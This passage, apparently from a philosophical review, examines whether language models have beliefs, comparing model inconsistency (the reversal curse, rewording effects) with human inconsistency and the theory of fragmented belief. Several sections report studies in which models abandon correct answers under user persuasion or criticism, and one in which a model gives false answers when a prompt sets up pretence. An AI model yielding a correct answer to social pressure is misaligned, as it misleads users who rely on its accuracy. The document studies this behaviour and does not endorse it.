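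Changing one's mind after hearing someone else's answer can be reasonable, because what people say is evidence. But a believer should be easier to persuade when it was guessing than when it had good grounds. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) found that when ChatGPT had already judged a user's solution to be wrong, it accepted that solution in conversation only slightly less often than it accepted users' solutions in general. Kumaran (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found two opposite biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models were too reluctant to abandon their first answers, but they also gave advice against those answers far more weight than advice in their favour, an imbalance that Bayes' rule can't justify.

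Some models are much easier than others to talk out of a right answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four persuasive messages arguing for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. After each message, they checked the model's view with a separate question that they left out of the conversation. On general factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B switched from right to wrong about 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 16%. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini switched 57% of the time. Asking the models to state their confidence made them switch sooner.

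The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, but the smaller models may have been much less sure. Many of the answers Llama changed could therefore have been guesses. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used questions on which any choice was correct. This let them test whether a model kept its choice as the text grew without also testing whether it knew the answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

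### The cost of dividing the believer

Treating each conversation as a separate believer removes much of the evidence for belief as well as much of the evidence against it. Smolin and Wilder's best evidence was that one number could predict a model's answers to 16 questions, each put to a different instance. If conflicts between instances don't count because the instances are different believers, agreement between them doesn't show that any one of them is consistent.

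Treating each instance of Gemini as a separate believer doesn't even explain the conflict over the river and the salt flat. Suppose each instance had a settled view about which place was further south, and 30% favoured the river. Then 30% should have said yes when asked about the river and 70% when asked about the salt flat. Whatever the split, the two figures should add up to 100%, apart from chance, but they were 1% and at most 37%. Differences of opinion between instances can't produce this result, so the form of the question must have affected the answers.

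If the question itself created a believer with a new opinion, as a defender could say, no two answers could ever be inconsistent. The interpretationist philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman set a limit that rules out this defence. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs, and warn against dividing the system too finely to find it.

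So there should be some reason besides the conflict itself to count more than one believer. One good reason is that the conversations contain different information. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell the same character incompatible things about a recent event. The character then holds opposite beliefs in the two conversations, which Beckmann and Butlin think is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. If two instances reason differently, that is also a reason to treat their estimates as separate, but not their knowledge of where Marie Curie was born.

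A change of character could justify counting two believers within one conversation, but only if the model also changed in other ways. If it gave up "2 + 2 = 4" and nothing else changed, there would be no reason to think that a new character had taken over. Researchers can also look for a change of character in the model's activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that tracked how far a model's activations had moved from those typical of its assistant character. They moved steadily away as a conversation led the model to describe itself as conscious, and the model stopped describing itself that way when the researchers held its activations near the assistant's.

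Even if a model's character really changes, it may still be the same believer. Beckmann and Butlin compare such a change to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally think of him as one person who changed. A model's new character can likewise draw on everything the old one said.

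Most of the conflicting answers to reworded, reversed and negated questions don't meet any of these conditions. The instances had the same weights, the same default character and the same information about the matter, and in many of the tests they answered without reasoning first. If only the wording of the question differed, it is fair to count the conflict as evidence that the model lacks that belief.

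## Are people inconsistent in the same ways?

Someone who accepts that a model has contradicted itself can still reply that people do too, and that nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. This reply is stronger the more alike the two kinds of inconsistency are. Psychologists have tested people for most of the failures that researchers find in models. People closely resemble some models on some of these tests and hardly resemble them on others.

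### Recalling a pair in reverse

People differ most from language models in their ability to reverse what they have learned. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana had 15 students study lists of 12 noun pairs, such as "journey" and "worship", reading each pair aloud from left to right. After a distracting task, the students saw one word from each pair and tried to recall the other. They succeeded 56.9% of the time when they saw the left-hand word and 56.5% when they saw the right-hand one. The largest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues trained could almost never reverse the facts it had learned.

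Equal averages don't prove that people store a single two-way link, because a student might learn some pairs in one direction and different pairs in the other. So Kahana tested every pair twice. Success in one direction strongly predicted success in the other, which we wouldn't expect if the two were independent. On a measure where 1 means that the first result fully predicts the second, the average was 0.91 when the direction changed between tests and 0.88 when it stayed the same.

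Recall works differently for words with related meanings. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reversed the direction of the test in each round and showed people the correct pair after every answer. For unrelated pairs such as "water" and "bus", accuracy rose by 24 percentage points from the first test to the second, so practice in one direction helped with the other. For related pairs such as "bird" and "flock", accuracy rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. It then rose by 9 points on the third test, which went in the same direction as the first.

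Popov and colleagues conclude that people store a related pair of words as two separate links, one in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found something similar in models that had learned to answer reversed questions, so storing one fact as two entries is no reason to deny that a model believes it. But people formed both links from seeing the two words together, and they did about as well on their first backward test as on the forward test before it. The models needed training that made them predict the entity that the reversed question would ask for.

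People reverse what they have learned even when this causes mistakes. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people by trial and error which of two pictures to choose after seeing a third. Suppose the right choice after picture A was B, but the right choice after B was C. When the options after B were A and C, anyone who had reversed the first rule would be tempted to choose A. A group of 20 people who learned only one-way rules like these chose correctly on 54% of such trials, barely better than guessing, and on 71% of trials without this temptation. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people showed this difference and pigeons did not. A model with the reversal curse would presumably not show it either.

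These experiments may overstate how well people recall pairs in both directions. The students Kahana tested had studied the pairs shortly before and knew that a test could go in either direction. Their task was more like using a fact in a prompt, which GPT-3 could reverse almost perfectly, than like recalling a fact from training.

Older knowledge is less symmetrical. *CLAD*, an article about a database of Chinese word associations, gives an English example: 69% of people respond to "canary" with "bird", but only 6% respond to "bird" with "canary". According to Kahana, people recalling a list in any order they like are about twice as likely to move to the next word as to the previous one. *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory* reports that people recall words learned in sequence better forwards than backwards. Most people who can recite the alphabet struggle to do it backwards, but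 they can do it slowly, and someone listing birds may well get to canaries. GPT-3, by contrast, gave the right composer no higher a probability than a random name.

### Reworded choices and opinions

Rewording a question that asks for a choice can greatly change how people answer. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this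 group chose the first programme.

Each person in this experiment read only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested changed their advice in about a third of cases when a chance of success was restated as a chance of failure. This doesn't show that models are more consistent than people, because the problems were different and the models could also answer "uncertain".

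Describing the outcomes as losses also had opposite effects, making people more willing to gamble and the models more cautious. This may reflect a difference between the tasks rather than between people and models. Tversky and Kahneman offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about a single risky action and varied which of its outcomes the prompt mentioned.

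People's opinions also shift between wordings that mean the same thing, or nearly the same. In a survey experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of one group of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain such results in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* by arguing that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. People have considerations on both sides, and they build an answer from whatever comes to mind when asked. Suppose a woman has four reasons to support a new road and two to oppose it, and answers according to the first one she thinks of. If each is equally likely to come first, she will support the road two-thirds of the time. If she is asked twice, the chance that her answers conflict is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 44%, even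 though neither the question nor her reasons have changed. Wording that reminds her of the objections will make her more likely to oppose the road.

This theory doesn't help someone who wants to defend the claim that models have beliefs, because it attributes unstable answers to not having a settled opinion. Applied to a model, it supports the sceptic's conclusion that the model has no view on the particular issue it was asked about. The theory also doesn't extend easily to well-known facts. People don't weigh up considerations to work out where they were born, and rewording the question doesn't change their answer.

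In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later defended the core of the theory. But he conceded that his earlier book had understated the force of opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may be unable to express in a survey. So unstable answers don't always mean that a person has no stable opinion.

### Moses, Chicago and a bowl of soup

Most people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson, who described this illusion in 1981, found that people noticed the mistake if the question named Richard Nixon instead. So people take in the name but let it pass if it roughly fits the story. We still credit them with the belief that the ark was Noah's, because they say "Noah" when asked directly. A model that goes along with a false detail in a question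 may likewise have the right information but fail to check the question against it.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for similar errors in both people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open-weight, short scenarios with a missing word and two options for filling it. In one, some soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to choose "warmer". Yet when the scenario said the soup got colder and the missing word was its location, people usually chose "table" over "stove".

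People were right 71% of the time on average. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like people's, was right 61% of the time. The two tended to do badly on the same kinds of scenario, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. For example, both did better when asked whether Chicago is still north of Ali after Ali turns around than when asked the same question about a painting.

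Changing one apparently irrelevant word could greatly change people's answers. 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said that about stew. The stew result probably isn't a failure of reasoning, because the task was to choose the likelier word, and someone who turns on a stove near a stew is usually about to heat it. The painting is a clearer case of faulty reasoning, because turning around can't change which way is north.

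Studdiford and Lupyan also asked a second group of people some questions twice. A wrong answer the first time nearly quadrupled the odds of a wrong answer the second time, and people offered justifications for their mistakes. So most of these errors weren't random slips. A person can evidently apply a piece of knowledge to cities and repeatedly fail to apply it to paintings.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. They examined Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scenario, such as "north of", and others mainly to the things in it, such as the painting. Switching off the heads that responded to things made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations affected the resemblance less than switching off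 heads at random. This is good evidence about why Gemma makes human-like errors, but it is only indirect evidence about people, because a brain could produce the same errors in another way.

The best models resembled people less because they made fewer of the mistakes people make. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. Saying "people do it too" therefore understates how well these models compare with people.

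### When the answer should change

A model can also be more consistent than people for a bad reason. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of moral or immoral actions and greatly altered the meaning of each by changing a few words. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw only the original versions or only the changed ones. The table gives average ratings for four of the actions.

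| Original action and change | People, original | People, changed | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; changed to "shave" | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners; changed to "rightfully" | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner; changed to "key" | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
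| Setting traps to kill stray cats; changed to "rats" | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across all 30 actions, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Even the ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25.

Giving the same answer twice is a sign of belief only if the two questions should have the same answer, so a score that only counted matching answers would wrongly rank GPT-4o-mini above people here. GPT-4o-mini seems to have reacted to the general subject, prisoners and a campaign to free them, and missed the word that determined the right answer. BERT's failure to distinguish "can" from "cannot" was an extreme case of the same problem. Tests of belief therefore need some rewordings that keep the meaning and some that change it.

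Some small shifts in the ratings have explanations other than a failure to detect the change. GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps rose by more than two points, so it probably took into account that the victims were now rats but still gave a disapproving rating. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and people may have given middling ratings because they were puzzled. All four models are also old now. But neither puzzlement nor a difference in values can easily explain why a model would rate freeing the guilty as highly as freeing the innocent.

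### Do whales have hair?

It is hard to show that one person holds contradictory beliefs about plain facts at the same time. Sommer and Lombrozo explain in *Do Whales Have Hair?* why some well-known findings fail to show it. People give different answers when asked twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, but those answers are guesses. An earlier study found that people who were more inclined to believe that Princess Diana was murdered were also more inclined to believe that she faked her death. Later research showed that this correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both theories, and rejecting both is consistent.

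Sommer and Lombrozo wrote four sets of three related questions and gave one set to each of 500 people. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Some people got the questions in that order, so they answered about whales before anything reminded them of the general rule. Others got them in the opposite order. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent. In the first order, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the second.

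Everyone then saw their three answers together and could say which, if any, they wanted to change. Nobody told them that anything was wrong. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want to change something than people with consistent ones. In a second experiment, with 274 people, 97% of the revisions by people with inconsistent answers to questions like these were to an answer responsible for the conflict.

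The second experiment also checked whether people had merely changed how they understood the questions. For comparison, it included question sets designed to cause this confusion. For example, someone might say that all ducks lay eggs, thinking of kinds of duck, and then say that male ducks don't. Among people whose answers to these sets conflicted, only 8% attributed the conflict to their answers rather than to how they read the questions, compared with 42% for sets like the one about whales.

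By the strictest count, 8% of the people in the second experiment gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and said the mistake was in the answers themselves. They make up a little over a third of the 21.9% who were inconsistent on the whale-type questions. The rest of that group may also have held contradictory beliefs, but it is harder to rule out that they misunderstood the questions.

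Sommer and Lombrozo think people enforce consistency only among beliefs that come to mind together, because checking all of them would be impossible. Someone with just 1,000 beliefs would have 499,500 pairs to compare. Comparing every pair would still miss the conflict about whales, which involves three beliefs. There are about 166 million sets of three. They also doubt that the conflict requires beliefs to be stored in separate compartments, since all three questions belong to one topic.

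Models show a similar pattern. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested were far more coherent when related questions were asked in the same conversation. Sommer and Lombrozo's participants could remember what they had just said, but a model answering in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. Some of the extra inconsistency in models therefore comes from how researchers question them.

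### What the reply can prove

Pointing out that people are inconsistent too is a sound objection to any standard for belief that people fail. If believing something required giving the same answer under every wording, or applying a rule equally well to cities and paintings, people would have few beliefs. People have many beliefs, so these standards are too strict.

But the reply doesn't show that models meet the standard that people meet. Experienced drivers sometimes stall, so an occasional stall doesn't mean that someone can't drive, but that doesn't show that a learner who stalls at every junction can drive. GPT-3's reversal failures and GPT-4o-mini's views on prisoners are more like the learner's stalls, because people don't fail in that way or to that extent. GPT-5.2's errors in everyday reasoning are more like the experienced driver's occasional stalls.

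To compare fairly how inconsistent people and models are, researchers have to give both the same questions. But most of the figures come from separate studies, each with questions chosen to produce mistakes. Sommer and Lombrozo looked for facts that people were unlikely to have put together before, and Humanity's First Exam, from Google researchers, kept only easy questions that at least one model had got wrong. Neither rate measures how often people or models contradict themselves in general.

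### Whether a model can put a conflict right

Whether people try to correct their contradictions may be a better test of belief than how many they make. Sommer and Lombrozo's participants often noticed a conflict without being told about it and wanted to correct the answer at fault. This is good evidence that their answers expressed beliefs, because someone who was only guessing would have little reason to correct one answer rather than the other.

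None of the model experiments described so far is quite this test. Filbry and colleagues' models mostly avoided giving conflicting answers within a conversation, which is different from correcting a conflict they had already created. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, a model criticised its earlier replies, but only because the researchers had added that exchange.

Researchers could run the whale experiment on a model almost unchanged. They would ask the three questions in the harder order within one conversation, then show the answers together and ask whether the model wanted to change any. They would have to avoid suggesting that something was wrong, because Tran found that telling a model it was mistaken could make it abandon a right answer. They would also include sets that the model had answered consistently. If it revised those just as often, it would be showing deference rather than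 an ability to find contradictions.

Even a successful correction would normally last only as long as the conversation. The model's weights wouldn't change, so the next user could get the same conflicting answers. Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the prompt in the next, which can preserve a correction but doesn't change the weights.

Developers can make a lasting correction by training the model further, but this is unlike a person noticing a mistake. To make reversed facts available, Golovneva and colleagues had to double the number of training tokens. If a fact and its reverse are stored separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest, correcting one may leave the other wrong. A model retrained to say that Volvo Buses makes the B58 might still omit the B58 when asked which buses Volvo makes.

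A model's failure to retain corrections isn't a good reason to deny that it has beliefs. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he kept much of what he had known before. If someone had pointed out that two of his old beliefs conflicted, he could have corrected himself and then forgotten the correction within minutes. The conflict would have come back, but we would still say that he had beliefs and had trouble learning. Sommer and Lombrozo didn't retest their participants later, so their experiment doesn't show how many went back to thinking that whales have no hair.

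## Can the theory of fragmented belief describe language models?

People with inconsistent beliefs about whales can still talk sensibly about them, because the conflicting beliefs rarely come to mind together. Philosophers have built the theory of fragmented belief on observations like this. According to the theory, people's beliefs fall into separate parts, each of which guides what they say and do in some situations but not in others. If the theory also fits language models, conflicting answers could mean that a model's beliefs are divided rather than absent. Philosophers developed the theory to explain people, though, so applying it to a model goes beyond what they wrote.

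### Two maps of Princeton

The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs could not all be true, although any two of them could be true together.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, this person points across the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the track if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

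Two maps explain all of this, though no single consistent map does. On the map he uses in the street, Nassau Street and the railway both run east–west. On the map he uses on the train, they both run north–south. The two maps also predict that on the train he will say Nassau Street runs north–south, which the list of three beliefs leaves open.

According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe. If a conclusion depends on two beliefs in different fragments, a person may never draw it. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge in deciding what to do.

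### Phone books, Jack and "mt"

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list people by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up its owner, then call and use the name to win the person's trust. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, note that a reverse phone book contains the same information as an ordinary one. The order of the entries affects only which questions a reader can answer quickly. Elga and Rayo call information accessible for a purpose if it is immediately available for that purpose.

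Their forgetful neighbour, Jack, is like a phone book in that he can recall an address from a name but not a name from an address. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say. He could therefore deliver a letter addressed to her but couldn't greet her by name through her door.

It is hard to say simply whether Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. If he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Even if he acquires the belief only when he hears her name, something about him beforehand must explain why he acquires it so easily. If the explanation is a memory, a full description of Jack still has to include which questions bring it back. Elga and Rayo conclude that any adequate account has to relate what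 a person knows to the situations in which the person can use that knowledge.

Elga and Rayo give another example, the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about this, although they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. In their view, solving the puzzle gives a person access, for a new purpose, to information they already had. Reasoning may do something similar for GPT-5, which recovered many facts that it couldn't recall when it had to answer immediately.

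### Why "believes both" is too thin

Elga and Rayo record such limits in an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, such as being given a name and asked for an apartment number, with the information the person can use in that condition. The information may be false, and the person need not have stored it in advance, just as a bookseller who prints books on demand can ship them quickly without keeping them in stock. The table predicts actions as well as answers, because people should do what would satisfy their desires if the information in the row for their current condition were true.

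The rows can also contain credences. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each choice condition its own set of credences, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value according to those credences.

Access tables are most useful when the rows conflict. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but just as confidently describes a fat man with no beard to a police artist. If she simply believed that the culprit had a beard, she would describe one to the artist. If she were unsure, she would hesitate, but she doesn't.

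We might say that she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't. But now imagine a second witness with the opposite pattern:

| Elicitation condition | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit out of a line-up | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping an artist draw the culprit | He had no beard | He had a beard |

A detective can predict what each witness will do next from the table, but not from the description "believes both", which is equally true of the two witnesses.

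The same applies to models. Suppose one model gives the right dose of a drug when it answers doctors' questions and the wrong dose when it writes leaflets for patients, while another model does the reverse. Both are inconsistent about the dose, but a hospital that wanted help with leaflets would have good reason to prefer the second.

Elga and Rayo think we should ascribe a belief to someone when their access table predicts enough of the behaviour that we expect from a person with that belief. They reject the idea that people believe whatever appears in at least one row. When the table predicts only some of the expected behaviour, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel speaks of "in-between belief".

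### An access table for GPT-3

Elga and Rayo don't discuss language models, but it is easy to build an access table for one with the reversal curse. For an invented piece of music that GPT-3 learned about description first, Berglund and colleagues' results give three rows:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible |
|---|---|
| The prompt describes the piece, and the task calls for the composer's name | Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* |
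| The prompt names the composer, and the task calls for the piece | Nothing relevant |
| The prompt states the fact, and the task calls for either | Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* |

The first two rows are like Jack's, except that the model produces names more easily. The table also gives predictions for tasks that were not in the experiment. The last two assume that researchers had also trained the model on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne was born in Oslo".

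| New task | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Address an invitation to the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* | It writes to Uriah Hawthorne |
| Write a concert programme note about Uriah Hawthorne | It leaves out *Abyssal Melodies* |
| Say where the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was born | It says Oslo, if it can write down his name first |
| Name a piece by the composer who was born in Oslo | It fails |

These predictions could easily be wrong. If the model could answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" but couldn't address the invitation, the first row would be too broad, and we would have to split it into one row for answering questions and another for writing letters. But the model might fail only because it was bad at writing invitations, so researchers would also need to give it the same tasks about a composer it could recall in both directions.

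The table has no prediction for "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose *Abyssal Melodies*?", because the question contains both the name and the piece. Egan's example of Lucille suggests this kind of question may need its own row. Lucille can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course".

### How many rows should a table have?

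If we add a row to an access table whenever a prediction fails, the table will eventually have a row for every prompt. It will then fit every recorded answer without explaining any of them. Elga and Rayo therefore require the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough for the table to describe that behaviour in a reasonably systematic way.

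Elga and Rayo don't say exactly how to balance the two. They mention two attitudes to the table. A realist thinks each person has one correct table, and tries to work out which it is. Someone who treats the table as a scientific model asks only whether it is useful. The second attitude is enough for comparing two tables for GPT-3, since one can predict its answers better than the other even if neither is uniquely correct.

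### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. He imagines a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street conflict in the same way as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Sometimes Magellan gives directions that would be right if the streets were parallel, and sometimes he doesn't. A defender of fragments says that different fragments are active at different times. Norby asks what "active" means, and his argument goes roughly like this:

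1. If Magellan believes that the streets are parallel, and the fragment with that belief is active, he will be disposed to act as if they are parallel.
2. For a fragment to be active is for Magellan to be disposed to act as if its contents are true.
3. So when Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel, he is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel.

The conclusion is true of everyone and predicts nothing. Psychologists could discover when each of Magellan's beliefs guides his behaviour, but Norby replies that we could then predict his behaviour from those discoveries alone, without the fragments.

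Norby also doubts that fragments match any division psychologists recognise. Whether a person recalls something depends on how recently and how often they have used the memory, and on what cues are present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal", and we don't need to suppose that the name was in a separate part of the mind.

A defender of the theory could make the weaker claim that a belief guides behaviour in some circumstances. Norby answers that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose you tell me that a man with a gold tooth stole your hat. To keep the conversation going, I may talk as if his tooth were gold even though I know it isn't.

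This part of the objection is especially serious for language models, because they readily play along with pretenses in their prompts. After a prompt announcing "opposite day", Gemma gave false answers accordingly. An access table could have a row of false information for such prompts, and it would predict Gemma's answers well. But nothing in the table would distinguish that row from one containing Gemma's real beliefs, if Gemma has any.

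### A useful description or real parts of the mind?

Elga and Rayo avoid one of Norby's criticisms by making no claim about mechanisms. The rows of their tables don't have to correspond to parts of the mind. Similarly, they say, ascribing a credence of 1/3 in rain to someone doesn't imply that the number 1/3 is written in their head. They also imagine a cantina full of aliens whose minds work in very different ways. Two of the aliens could still have the same information in the same condition. By the same reasoning, Jack and GPT-3 can have similar access tables even though they fail to recall things for entirely different reasons.

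Neutrality about mechanisms doesn't answer the charge that the theory is trivial. A better answer is that a table isn't trivial if it specifies its conditions in advance. "GPT-3 can name the composer when the prompt describes the piece" could have turned out false for the next wording that Berglund and colleagues tried. Norby could accept this and reply that the prediction comes from a rule about cues. For the reversal curse, he would be right. The model can produce what came second in its training text when given what came first. That one rule covers every fact in the experiment, and calling the result a fragment adds nothing to it.

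Fragments do help explain why several beliefs change together. When Lewis boarded the train, his view of which way the street ran should have changed along with his view of the railway, although nothing about the train was a cue for the street in particular. If each belief only had a separate list of cues, it would be a coincidence that the two changed together.

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) go further and argue that fragments are real structures in the human mind. In their theory, people store information in many separate fragments and usually update one at a time. The mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments. The same belief can be stored in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change.

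Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth said it hadn't. Later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers. When asked what might have caused the toxic fumes, for example, one person wrote "Burning paint". Yet more than 90% remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think these people believed both messages and used one or the other depending on whether the question was about causes.

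In another experiment, reading that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more likely to later judge the statement true, even if they could correctly name the skirt when asked. This resembles some model failures, because a person could answer one question correctly and still accept a false answer to another.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also try to predict which fragment will become active before seeing what a person does, which is necessary to meet Norby's objection. They think each fragment has a heading, usually the place where the person learned the information. Someone who learns a new word in a café files it under that café and will recall it faster when reminded of the place. If no heading fits, the mind searches under some other feature of the situation, then in the fragment it used most recently, and finally in the largest one.

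The proposal fits the finding that people remember things better in the room where they learned them. But Norby can explain this too, since a room is a cue. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit their principles are speculative and suspect the truth is somewhere between separate fragments and a single connected web of beliefs.

Other philosophers doubt that fragments describe even people very well. Johnston (2022) argues in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that it can be rational to reason with two conflicting fragments at once. Someone who has failed several times to quit smoking has good evidence that she will smoke again, but she can hardly plan to quit without believing that she won't. Both beliefs matter when she decides whether to give away her cigarettes.

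In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls fragmentation "a crude simplification". A weak chess player can often combine two or three facts about a position but not the seven or eight needed to see checkmate coming. Dividing the facts into fragments doesn't explain this, because the player can combine any two or three of them. Schwarz thinks that failures to use information may depend on details that can't be described simply. If so, it would be unfair to deny that a model has beliefs just because no short access table fits it perfectly.

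### A test for models

Elga and Rayo's requirements suggest a test that they didn't propose. Fragmented belief gains support if a few stable conditions predict a model's answers to new prompts, but not if researchers need a separate row for each wording.

Suppose researchers ask a model about one claim in 20 wordings, ten each of two kinds. The model accepts the claim 90% of the time under the first kind and 20% of the time under the second. The researchers then write equal numbers of new wordings of each kind and use three tables to forecast the model's answers. They count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and score each forecast by its squared difference from the answer, so lower scores are better.

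| Access table | Forecast of acceptance for new wordings | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One row for everything | 55% | 0.248 |
| Two rows, one for each kind of wording | 90% or 20% | 0.125 |
| Twenty rows, one for each old wording | 55%, for want of anything better | 0.248 |

If the true rate is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². For the first kind of wording, this is 0.09 + 0.1225 with the one-row table and only 0.09 with the two-row table. The 0.09 comes from the model's own randomness.

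The 20-row table fits the original answers best, but it has no row for a new wording, so it predicts answers to new wordings no better than a single row does. If the model's answers had varied as much from wording to wording without following the two kinds, the two-row table would have lost its advantage too.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a habit can also be predictable. A model that agrees with everything accepts "this is a courts question" and "this is not a courts question" every time. A table with two rows, one for each form of the question, would predict its answers perfectly, but the model wouldn't be using any information about the case. Researchers would have to check whether the information in each answer also guided the model's behaviour in other tasks. If, when it read the negative form, the model really had the information that the case didn't belong in the courts,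 it should send the case somewhere else. They would also have to rule out pretence, for example by checking whether the model changed its answer when it received new evidence.

### Which failures would pass?

Some capable models can be described with only one row for some subjects. Smolin and Wilder could predict these models' decisions about a patient from a single credence, and adding a second number barely improved the predictions. In less capable models, the stated probability predicted the rest of the model's answers much less well. This could be a sign of fragmentation, but those models' answers were also much noisier.

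The reversal curse would very probably pass the predictive part of the test, because it persisted with wordings that GPT-3 had not seen. But the second row of GPT-3's table is empty, whereas each of the witness's rows contains a definite view. The theory therefore describes GPT-3 as having a one-sided memory, like Jack, rather than conflicting views.

The difference between producing an answer and recognising one also looks general enough to pass, since none of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reversed questions when given a choice of answers. However, a model that has access to an answer when checking it can't always tell it from a wrong one. Gemma, for example, rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally.

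The closest parallel to Lewis's two maps is the conversation that changed Gemma's answers about chakras but hardly affected its answers about general facts. A table with one row for ordinary conversations and one for conversations like this might predict Gemma's answers to new questions about chakras. But if Gemma was playing a role, as Lampinen and colleagues think, this case would fail the check for pretence.

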